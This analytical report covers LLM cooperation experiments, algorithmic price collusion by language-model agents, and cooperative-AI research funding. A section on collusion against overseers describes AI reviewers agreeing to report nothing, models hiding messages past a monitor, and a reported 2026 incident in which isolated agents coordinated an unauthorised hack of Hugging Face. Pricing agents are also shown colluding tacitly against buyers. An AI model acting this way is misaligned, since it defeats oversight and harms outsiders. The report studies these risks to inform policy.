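If general capability reliably produced cooperation, models trained to reason at length should contribute more to shared projects. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) with a public goods game played by seven copies of a model over 15 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven shared one pot, each contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but about 0.23 to the contributor.

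Before contributing, players chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward or punish one another. Members could use a further 20 tokens for this. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the recipient. Each player would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully, and with 40 if nobody contributed.

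| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 |
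| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every conventional one. People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. But the models differed in more than reasoning, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, averaging 9.3 tokens at low effort and 12.6 at high effort. That evidence is also weak, because the researchers could afford only one run at high effort and one run of o1-preview. Groups at high effort also ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have had by contributing nothing, probably because each punishment destroyed four tokens.

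*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found that reasoning reduced cooperation in economic games. Groups that included reasoning models earned less in total, even when some members didn't reason explicitly. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may behave differently.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't tell the models what to aim for in the public goods game. A model that contributed nothing may have assumed that it should maximise its own tokens and reasoned correctly from there, so the low contributions don't prove that these models lacked the skill to cooperate.

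These findings weaken the view that cooperation comes automatically with general capability. But funders need evidence that cooperation can improve while general capability and coercive skill stay roughly the same. Researchers could look for this by training a model to cooperate and testing all three before and after, which none of these experiments did.

### Tools outside the model

One way to advance cooperation without advancing general capabilities is to build tools that agents can use. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish AI agents from tools for fostering cooperation, such as reputation systems and platforms for group decisions. A skill trained into a model is available wherever the model is used, but a contract platform, a tamper-resistant log or a mediator's published rules can help agents cooperate without changing any model.

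In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts greatly increased cooperation without any retraining. Yadav and colleagues also got large improvements without changing the models. Explicit instructions to request what was missing, send what others asked for and submit immediately roughly doubled the output of the less competent models. Paying senders a small bonus of 10% helped with models that had withheld information. This kind of work looks like project Y in its effect on the models themselves.

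Agents still have to be able and willing to use the tool. GPT-4o, for example, didn't always delegate to a mediator when it recognised that it should. In the public goods game, o1-mini mostly stayed out of the group with sanctions, while o3-mini at medium effort always joined but contributed little more than half its tokens. The conventional Llama model used this institution far better than either, so using a tool well doesn't seem to require the strongest reasoning.

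More capable agents may also be better at using a tool to exploit weaker ones. Suppose a weaker agent gains 2 from a contract if it understands the terms but loses 6 if it misses a hidden clause. Signing is worthwhile only if the chance of missing the clause is below 25%. Language models already misjudge some short programs that nobody wrote to mislead them, and a clever opponent could make a clause harder to spot. The contract platform could therefore start to harm weaker agents as their opponents improve, even if the platform never changed.

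The contract experiments are somewhat reassuring, because even the weakest models gained from contracts. But those contracts were simple payment schedules, with little room for hidden clauses. In other settings, standard terms checked by an independent party would give weaker agents similar protection.

Another difficulty is that a tool can make a group more capable without changing any of its members. When better instructions doubled the number of completed tasks, they improved the group's cooperation and also doubled its output. The same instructions might help a group of agents write software or plan a fraud. The test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended would not detect this if researchers measured general capability one model at a time, so they would also have to test whole groups with and without the tool.

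Tools also can't always be separated from models. A simple escrow program contains no AI, but the Habermas Machine and some confidential intermediaries depend on language models. Such tools improve as models improve, and a funder who pays to train better models for them may also advance general capability.

The case for advancing cooperative capabilities separately from general ones is strongest for simple tools whose rules a weak agent can check. A funder could test such a tool by pairing strong agents with weak ones and measuring what the weak agents gain, then repeating the test when more capable models appear.

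## When cooperation among AI systems harms others

A contract platform can benefit every agent that uses it, weak or strong, and still leave other people worse off. This problem differs from misuse, such as when an extortionist uses a commitment device against the person he is dealing with. Two sellers who use the same device to keep their prices high are cooperating, which is what its designers wanted, but they harm buyers who aren't part of the agreement. Making the device harder to misuse wouldn't protect those buyers.

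Dafoe and colleagues give other examples of cooperation that societies forbid, such as students sharing answers in an exam. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, no clear technical line separates such collusion from the cooperation people want. An agent that gets better at one will probably get better at the other.

### Two sellers and nine buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs 1 to make. Four buyers would each pay up to 2 for one unit, and five others would each pay up to 1.4. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price is 1, and all nine people buy. If the sellers' agents agree to charge 2, only the first four buy, and they gain nothing because they pay exactly what the product is worth to them.

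| | Gain at a price of 1 | Gain at a price of 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Seller B | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Buyers (4 × 1 + 5 × 0.4 at the lower price) | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | −2 |

The sellers gain 4 of the 6 that the buyers lose. Nobody gains the other 2, because five people go without a product they value at more than it costs to make. Better cooperation between the sellers therefore lowers total welfare by 2.

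The same skill could help two firms settle a dispute over a late delivery, with a gain of 2 each and no harm to others. If a share *h* of agreements raise prices, each with a net loss of 2, the average effect of an agreement is 4(1 − *h*) − 2*h*, or 4 − 6*h*. A researcher who puts *h* between 10% and 30% expects an average gain of 2.2 to 3.4, so the skill seems worth having even though its exact value is uncertain. One who puts *h* between 50% and 80% expects anything from a gain of 1 to a loss of 0.8.

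Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether the total effect of developing a cooperative capability is good or bad, not only about its size. A funder who is unsure only of the size may spend too much or too little on a good project, but if the total effect is bad, spending more may do more harm.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without a contract. In the example, each earns 2 per period at the high price. A seller that charges slightly less wins all four buyers and earns almost 4 that period, but earns nothing afterwards if the other seller responds by charging 1 from then on. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating earns more than undercutting if *p*, the chance of another period, is at least one half, because the expected total from cooperating, 2/(1 − *p*), is then at least 4. Economists call this tacit collusion, because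 the sellers coordinate only through the prices they set.

Learning algorithms can find such strategies without help. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, an early form of reinforcement learning. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, though they couldn't communicate. They punished a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. Varying costs, demand and the number of sellers gave similar results.

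Some economists doubted that firms would use Q-learning, because it needs long and costly training and rivals can easily exploit it. Language models avoid the training problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. They tested two prompts, running each 21 times for 300 periods. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that their rival was a computer.

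Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts. Under the prompt that only repeated the importance of profit, the two firms' combined profits came close to those of a monopolist who owned both. Prices were lower under the other prompt, which included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A firm could therefore raise prices considerably with a prompt that looks harmless.

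To look for a cause, Fish and colleagues also stopped runs partway through, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and restarted the runs. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A later version of the paper reports high prices with GPT-5.2 as well, so more capable models haven't removed the problem. Agents can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products did this without being told to.

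Evidence from real markets is thinner. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a study in which adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. These are increases in the margin, not the price. If a station made 10 cents on a litre that sold for €1.50, a 28% increase would add 2.8 cents. Collusion was only inferred from the margins, but the increases are what tacit collusion would produce.

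### When price collusion breaks down

By the same arithmetic, high prices are harder to sustain when there are more sellers or when sellers are slower to notice undercutting. With *n* sellers, each earns 4/*n* at the high price but could take almost 4 by undercutting, so *p* has to be at least 1 − 1/*n*, or 80% for five sellers. With two sellers, the threshold rises from 50% to about 71% if the other seller takes one extra period to notice an undercut.

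Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
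| Two with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory, but three sellers kept prices further above the competitive level than two did. With five sellers, collusion might still have emerged in a longer experiment. Unequal ability gave buyers almost no protection, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Keppo and colleagues point out that German margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted algorithms.

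How a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Standard learning algorithms usually ended up near the competitive price. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price each period. Models that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their plans only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price.

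In further tests, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change, although results varied widely between runs. Mixing different kinds of seller didn't always keep prices down. In one run, a language model competed with a simple program that raised its price after every sale. The model matched each increase, and both reached the maximum allowed price by period 21. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only a firm's model and prompt could miss the cause of high prices.

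### Collusion against overseers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines AI collusion as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The definition covers cases that nobody intended and that existing law may not forbid. It also covers cooperation between systems that share a goal their developers would reject, and so have no conflict of interest to overcome.

Collusion of that kind could undermine AI safety, since many proposals for controlling advanced systems rely on one system checking another. If two AI reviewers each catch 90% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. But if they agree to report nothing, adding the second reviewer only makes people wrongly confident that dangerous actions will be caught.

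Reading the systems' messages may not be enough to prevent this. The same report describes an experiment in which GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. Nobody had trained the models for this task, and all of them are now several generations old.

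In July 2026, OpenAI agents acting without authorisation coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes the incident. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they worked together to pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

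No person had agreed to this cooperation, and it harmed an outside company. One incident can't establish how common such behaviour is, and this one isn't evidence that research on cooperative AI contributed to it. But it weakens the assumption that agents will be unable to act together if researchers hold back from developing that ability.

### What the sign depends on

Better cooperation among AI systems is more likely to do harm when the systems are misaligned with their principals. Aligned agents reach agreements that at least their principals would want, whereas an agreement between misaligned systems may benefit no person. But even when agents are aligned with their principals, their cooperation can do more harm than good. The pricing agents pursued profits as instructed, and buyers paid higher prices as a result.

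Whether cooperation helps or harms also depends on whether the people affected are parties to the agreement. Suppose the buyers' agents join the negotiation and everyone settles on a price of 1.3. All nine buyers buy, the sellers earn 2.7 between them, and the buyers keep 3.3. The total is 6, as it was under competition, but the sellers now get some of it.

The buyers can insist on such a deal only if they have the skill to bargain as a group and refuse a price of 2, so it matters who acquires a capability. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that broadly distributed gains in cooperative skill are beneficial, but gains among sellers alone could make collusion worse, as the German petrol stations suggest. The skill has to reach the people who would otherwise be harmed by other people's agreements, and they are often too numerous and scattered to negotiate together.

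Finally, the effect on outsiders depends on what would happen without cooperation. The sellers' agreement is harmful because it replaces healthy competition, which kept the price close to the cost. But suppose two states' military AI systems are about to fight a battle that would do 5 units of harm to each state and 20 to civilians. A truce would prevent all 30 units, including the 20 to civilians, who had no part in negotiating it. Outsiders can therefore benefit from an agreement, and an assessor who counted every excluded group as a victim would mistake this benefit for a harm.

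### Choosing a policy under doubt

Advocates of broad cooperation can point out that the truce is worth as much as preventing 15 of the price agreements. They can also argue that the law should deal with harmful agreements, so that researchers don't have to hold back a useful skill. Regulators appear willing to hold firms responsible. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official's remark that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But it is hard to attribute intent to an algorithm, and laws written for human cartels may not cover sellers that never communicate. Promoting cooperation broadly is easiest to defend when the likely alternative is a destructive conflict.

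A second policy is to promote only tools that outsiders can inspect. A regulator could read the contracts on a public platform and reject those that fix prices. Inspection offers less protection against tacit collusion, which requires no special tool. To detect it, the regulator would have to test the whole system as the firm uses it and watch the resulting prices. Openness can also help colluders, since published prices let sellers detect undercutting quickly. The tools should therefore give information to regulators and affected people without giving rivals more than they need. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists a few direct remedies, such as setting larger minimum steps between prices or rewording agents' messages to remove hidden signals. Researchers have mostly tried these in simple settings.

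Others would put alignment before cooperative capabilities. The Hugging Face incident strengthens their case, because a misaligned system is more dangerous if it can recruit others. Developers also have good reason to keep AI systems that check one another from cooperating at all. But waiting for alignment is weaker as a general policy, because agents that faithfully serve their principals can still fight on behalf of rivals or overcharge buyers on behalf of sellers.

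No single policy suits all these settings. The second policy is the most convincing for markets, where most of the evidence comes from, provided that inspection covers prices as well as code. A funder could also favour capabilities that bring affected people into an agreement, such as tools that help many small buyers negotiate together.

### The value of learning the sign

An estimate near zero can mean that a project hardly matters, or that large benefits and large harms are about equally likely. Suppose a project will do either 10 of good or 10 of harm, with equal probability. Its expected value is zero, so a funder has no reason to support it. But if a study can show in advance whether the project will do good or harm, the funder can go ahead only if it will do good. The expected value is then 0.5 × 10 = 5, or 4 if the study costs 1.

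The study can be worthwhile even if it is sometimes wrong. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, the funder goes ahead with a good project 40% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time. The expected value is 4 − 1 = 3, or 2 after paying for the study. The study breaks even if it is right 60% of the time. If everyone already knew that the project's effect was close to zero, the same study would be worth nothing.

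This argument assumes somebody can act on the answer. If companies will build the capability whatever the study finds, a funder can't prevent the harm by declining to pay. The study may still help a regulator, as the finding about hidden prices could. Research on collusion can also make collusion easier, because sellers can copy the prompts that an experiment finds most profitable. Researchers could reduce that danger by measuring how outsiders fare when agents use tools that firms have already deployed.

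## How the criteria affected research funding after 2020

The Cooperative AI Foundation provides the best evidence on whether funders act on judgements about which capabilities do good or harm, because it has publicly preferred differential progress since about 2022 and publishes short descriptions of its grants. These descriptions show what it funded, but not what it would have funded without that preference.

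### The foundation's money

The foundation's $15 million commitment came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Macroscopic Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2025). The money arrives in instalments, although the foundation has called it an endowment. *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, from the Charity Commission for England and Wales, records about £6.8 million of income from 2022 to 2024 and no endowment income. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) describes a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from the same donor, including $3.0 million for 2024.

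Jesse Clifton, who argued for differential progress in the 2022 seminar, is now a grantmaking officer at the donor, Macroscopic Ventures, and became a trustee of the foundation in June 2025.

Only part of the foundation's spending goes to research projects. Grants made up 77% of its expenditure in 2023 and 59% in 2024, when it spent more on staff and events. The £1.03 million it recorded as grants in 2024 included £278,142 for PhD fellowships.

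### Twelve grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed twelve research grants in December 2024. In the table, "fits" means a project mainly measures cooperation or studies norms and group decisions. "Double-edged" means it develops an ability the foundation or its course describes as dual-use. "Unclear" covers general theory and studies whose uses depend on their results.

| Subject and institution | Years | Amount | Capability | Stated preference |
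|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, deception and related skills in language models (Washington, Berkeley) | 2023–25 | $450,000 | Measurement | Fits |
| Measures of cooperativeness (Michigan) | 2024–26 | $347,424 | Measurement | Fits |
| How cooperative norms emerge (Washington) | 2024–26 | $293,574 | Institutions | Fits |
| Combining many people's preferences (Harvard) | 2024–25 | $233,264 | Institutions | Fits |
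| Melting Pot contest (MIT) | 2023–24 | $134,175 | Measurement | Fits |
| Learning among other learners, including influencing them (Oxford) | 2021–23 | £166,370 | Modelling others | Double-edged |
| Commitment by a leading player (Harvard) | 2024 | $140,000 | Commitment | Double-edged |
| Inferring and signalling intentions (Cornell) | 2023–25 | $123,682 | Modelling others | Double-edged |
| Opponent shaping (University College London) | 2023 | £10,000 | Modelling others | Double-edged |
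| Game theory for advanced agents (Carnegie Mellon) | 2021–25 | $500,000 | Several | Unclear |
| How people judge helping and hindering (Stanford) | 2024–25 | $500,000 | Modelling others | Unclear |
| When agents learn to cooperate spontaneously (Bonn) | 2023–25 | €172,000 | Several | Unclear |

The grants total about $3.1 million, at $1.25 to the pound and $1.08 to the euro. Roughly 47% went to projects that fit the criteria, 15% to double-edged ones and 38% to unclear ones. These shares depend heavily on a few judgements. For example, the Stanford project builds on models of theory of mind to explain how people judge an agent's intentions. Moving it to the double-edged group would raise that group's share to 31%.

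A project that meets the criteria can still turn out badly, as the Melting Pot contest apparently did by rewarding general competence more than cooperation. The Washington and Berkeley benchmark could help developers train models to deceive, but the researchers hope measuring skills such as deception and coercion will help people defend against models that use them.

The commitment project at Harvard shows how much the classification can depend on who uses the result. It studies Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other players respond. If the leader designs the game, as a regulator does when choosing a tax, the research may improve an institution. But if the leader is one of the agents, it could use the same methods to find the most profitable threat.

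The Oxford and Carnegie Mellon grants began in 2021, before the seminar that set out the preference, and neither clearly fits it. Among the ten later grants, about 60% of the money went to projects that fit and 11% to double-edged ones. This change is in the expected direction, but two grants are a very small baseline. Both also helped to establish new laboratories, which a funder might choose mainly for the people who run them.

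### Why fund double-edged work?

In an early call for proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation said it wanted to keep the scope "as wide as possible" because the field was new. For 2024, it planned a broad portfolio of activities so that it could learn what worked before making bolder bets (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). A funder with this plan might fund some research on opponent shaping even if it doubted the method's value.

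The foundation also needed researchers. Its Oxford grant paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in Jakob Foerster's laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists Foerster, Vincent Conitzer and Natasha Jaques as advisors, and Akbir Khan, who led the opponent-shaping project, as an affiliate. Grants to these four or their teams account for about 37% of the total. They may have taken these roles after receiving the grants, and in a small field the same people are often obvious choices as both advisors and grantees. The foundation's rules allow such grants, and external reviewers play an important part in assessing them. Still, the researchers' standing may explain some of these choices better than any view about their methods.

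Another possible reason is that studying an ability differs from promoting it. The 2024 strategy says that the foundation and its grantees seek to "control" cooperation, and explains that it avoided the word "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. This reasoning fits the Cornell project fairly well, since that project aims partly to define intention. It fits the opponent-shaping project less well, because that work extended existing methods to more complex games, which probably made them more useful for shaping opponents.

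### The 2024 round and the change of 2025

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation received just over 350 applications and funded three, worth £657,000 in total. Its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* explains that a large majority of the applications were out of scope and that the three grants used less than half the budget, which must therefore have been more than £1.3 million.

A funder's preference for one kind of project over another has little effect when there is money left over. If the funder can afford both a safe project and one whose results could be misused, it only has to decide whether each is better than nothing. The foundation was evidently willing to leave money unspent, but it hasn't published how often it did so because of doubts about misuse.

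The way decisions were made may also have weakened the criteria's effect on funding. Outside advisors made the final recommendations to the trustees in 2024, and different people took part in different rounds. The foundation found it hard to keep the advisors consistently engaged or to learn from earlier decisions. For 2025 it gave staff responsibility for the recommendations, partly to bring decisions into line with its strategy.

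It also replaced the wide scope with a list of research areas. The two high priorities were evaluating cooperation-relevant capabilities and evaluating the corresponding propensities, meaning what systems tend to do. The first includes the question of how far differential development is possible, and the Cooperative AI Foundation was particularly likely to fund definitions and measures that separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. A funder needs such measures to apply the asymmetric-benefit criterion confidently, so the foundation was now funding research into whether its own preference was workable.

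The Cooperative AI Foundation published five further grants in July 2025:

- Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University received 639,830 Swedish kronor to study coercive capabilities. It was the first grant in a new track for early-career researchers.
- Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk received £74,344 to study how models acquire goals such as spite, and how training could select for cooperative dispositions.
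- Eugene Vinitsky at New York University received $150,974 for agents that adapt quickly to new teams. The project also tests how well they resist exploitation.
- Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard received $213,707 for AI tools that support negotiators in humanitarian crises.
- The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received 373,000 kronor to study the risks that interacting agents pose to international security.

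At ten kronor to the dollar, Hatz's grant is worth about $64,000. Her grant and Taylor's match the two new priorities most closely and together make up about 28% of the money in this group. That is a modest share for the two top priorities, but early-career grants are limited to £100,000, and the foundation had not yet published four other grants from 2025. Hatz's project is the clearest sign that concern about dual use affected a grant, because the foundation gives that concern as the reason for the work in its description.

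### The 2026 fund

In June 2026 the foundation and its partners, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, announced their fund of up to $10 million, about three times the value of the twelve earlier grants. It could pay for ten projects at the maximum of $1 million each, or for 33 at the smaller tier's limit of $300,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes four areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic settings, such as virtual marketplaces, in which researchers can compare ways to make groups of agents safer.
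- **The science of agent networks:** how collective capabilities emerge, and how networks of agents fail or become unstable.
- **Agent infrastructure:** stress tests of protocols for identity, reputation and commitment.
- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor agents already in use and limit the harm they do together.

Most of the work in these areas would involve looking for failures or containing them, which suits a funder worried about misuse. None of the areas is mainly about making individual agents better at persuading, predicting or binding one another. Testbeds are a partial exception, since developers can use a realistic marketplace to train better negotiators as well as to find dangerous ones.

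Of the three criteria, only neglect has its own test in the selection rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations, one of which is whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes a commercial solution unlikely. The list has no separate test for asymmetric benefit or robustness to misuse, even though the foundation's earlier assessment criteria included whether a project might contribute to more dangerous systems. Reviewers could still consider misuse when they judge a project's impact, and each funder may add its own conditions. But an applicant could satisfy the published list without explaining who might abuse a new commitment protocol.

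Applications closed in early August, and the partners expect to announce the recipients in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog had listed no awards by 9 September, and none appear to have been announced since, so for now only the fund's stated aims can be compared with the criteria.

### ARIA and other funders

ARIA's £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme is far larger than the joint fund and about twenty times the size of the foundation's twelve grants at the same exchange rate. The programme supports tools that let agents make and enforce agreements without a central intermediary. ARIA argues mainly that such tools would allow new kinds of coordination while preserving pluralism, so that many independent parties could work together without handing control to one of them.

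That argument overlaps with the case for verification based on the three criteria, but it doesn't depend on a general policy of speeding up cooperative capabilities ahead of coercive ones. ARIA could reach the same decision because it expects agents to need secure contracts. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a page about another of its programmes, lists Scaling Trust as still open for funding.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project covers some of the same disciplines. Its research includes game theory, economics and cryptography, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that more than £27 million was available in February 2026, when the project awarded its first grants to 60 teams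 in eight countries. The research is meant to make AI systems act as people intend, so any benefit to cooperation between rival principals would be a by-product.

Leading AI developers and philanthropists set up another fund, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives its size as more than $10 million and its aims as reducing risks and supporting independent evaluations of advanced models. Schmidt Sciences backs this fund and is a partner in the 2026 call. Funding for testing AI systems was therefore growing outside cooperative AI, from some of the same sources.

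### Did the criteria cause the shift?

Advances in language models could instead explain the trend in the twelve grants. Of the five projects that fit the preference, three are about language models, and those three received about 75% of the group's money. All three began in 2023 or later, when language models had become good enough to negotiate in ordinary language. Even a funder with no view on differential progress would have had good reason to start measuring what the models could do.

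The same problem affects the 2025 call. The foundation published practical reasons for changing its grant programme: too many irrelevant proposals, too few fundable ones and too much work for reviewers. It did not list differential progress as a reason, but mentioned it in the description of the high-priority area. The preference for differential progress therefore probably influenced which questions the foundation asked once it had decided to narrow its scope.

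The spread of agents is the most direct explanation for the 2026 fund. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) presents the call as a response to a new era with millions of agents, after a decade of work on individual models. In its job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation says advanced agents are entering society much sooner than it had expected. The call cites three recent papers as its inspiration, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation. The 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues appears only among the earlier works those papers build on.

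The call opened a month before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted it, though it may affect which proposals succeed. Some of the foundation's students were already concerned about harmful cooperation. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, from February, describes one fellow who will study how agents coordinate covertly and another who will use decoy agents to look for collusion.

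On this evidence, the preference for differential progress had a limited effect, seen most clearly in the wording of the 2025 priorities and in Hatz's grant. The larger move towards measurement and oversight would probably have happened without it.

### What the records leave out

A list of funded projects doesn't show how selective a funder was, because it leaves out the rejected proposals. Suppose two funders each receive 40 proposals and fund ten, two of which are double-edged. The first received 30 double-edged proposals, so it accepted 7% of those and 80% of the others. The second received only eight, so it accepted 25% of both kinds. Their published lists could look the same, even though the first funder strongly avoided double-edged work and the second ignored the distinction.

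The lists also don't show changes made before approval. By the end of 2024, the foundation had not funded any proposal in its new programme without conditions or revisions. Reviewers may have asked a team to drop a risky experiment or keep some results private, or they may only have asked for a clearer budget. There is also no record of researchers who read the priorities and decided not to apply.

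The amounts also don't measure what the research achieved. A small grant for opponent shaping could matter more than a large one for a benchmark nobody uses. Writing for the foundation in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) says that many funded projects are unfinished and that it is too early to judge their long-term effects.

The foundation could make its criteria easier to test by publishing anonymous totals for each round: how many proposals raised dual-use concerns, how many it rejected for that reason, and how many it changed. The partners could do this for the 2026 fund, which will soon produce a large new set of decisions.
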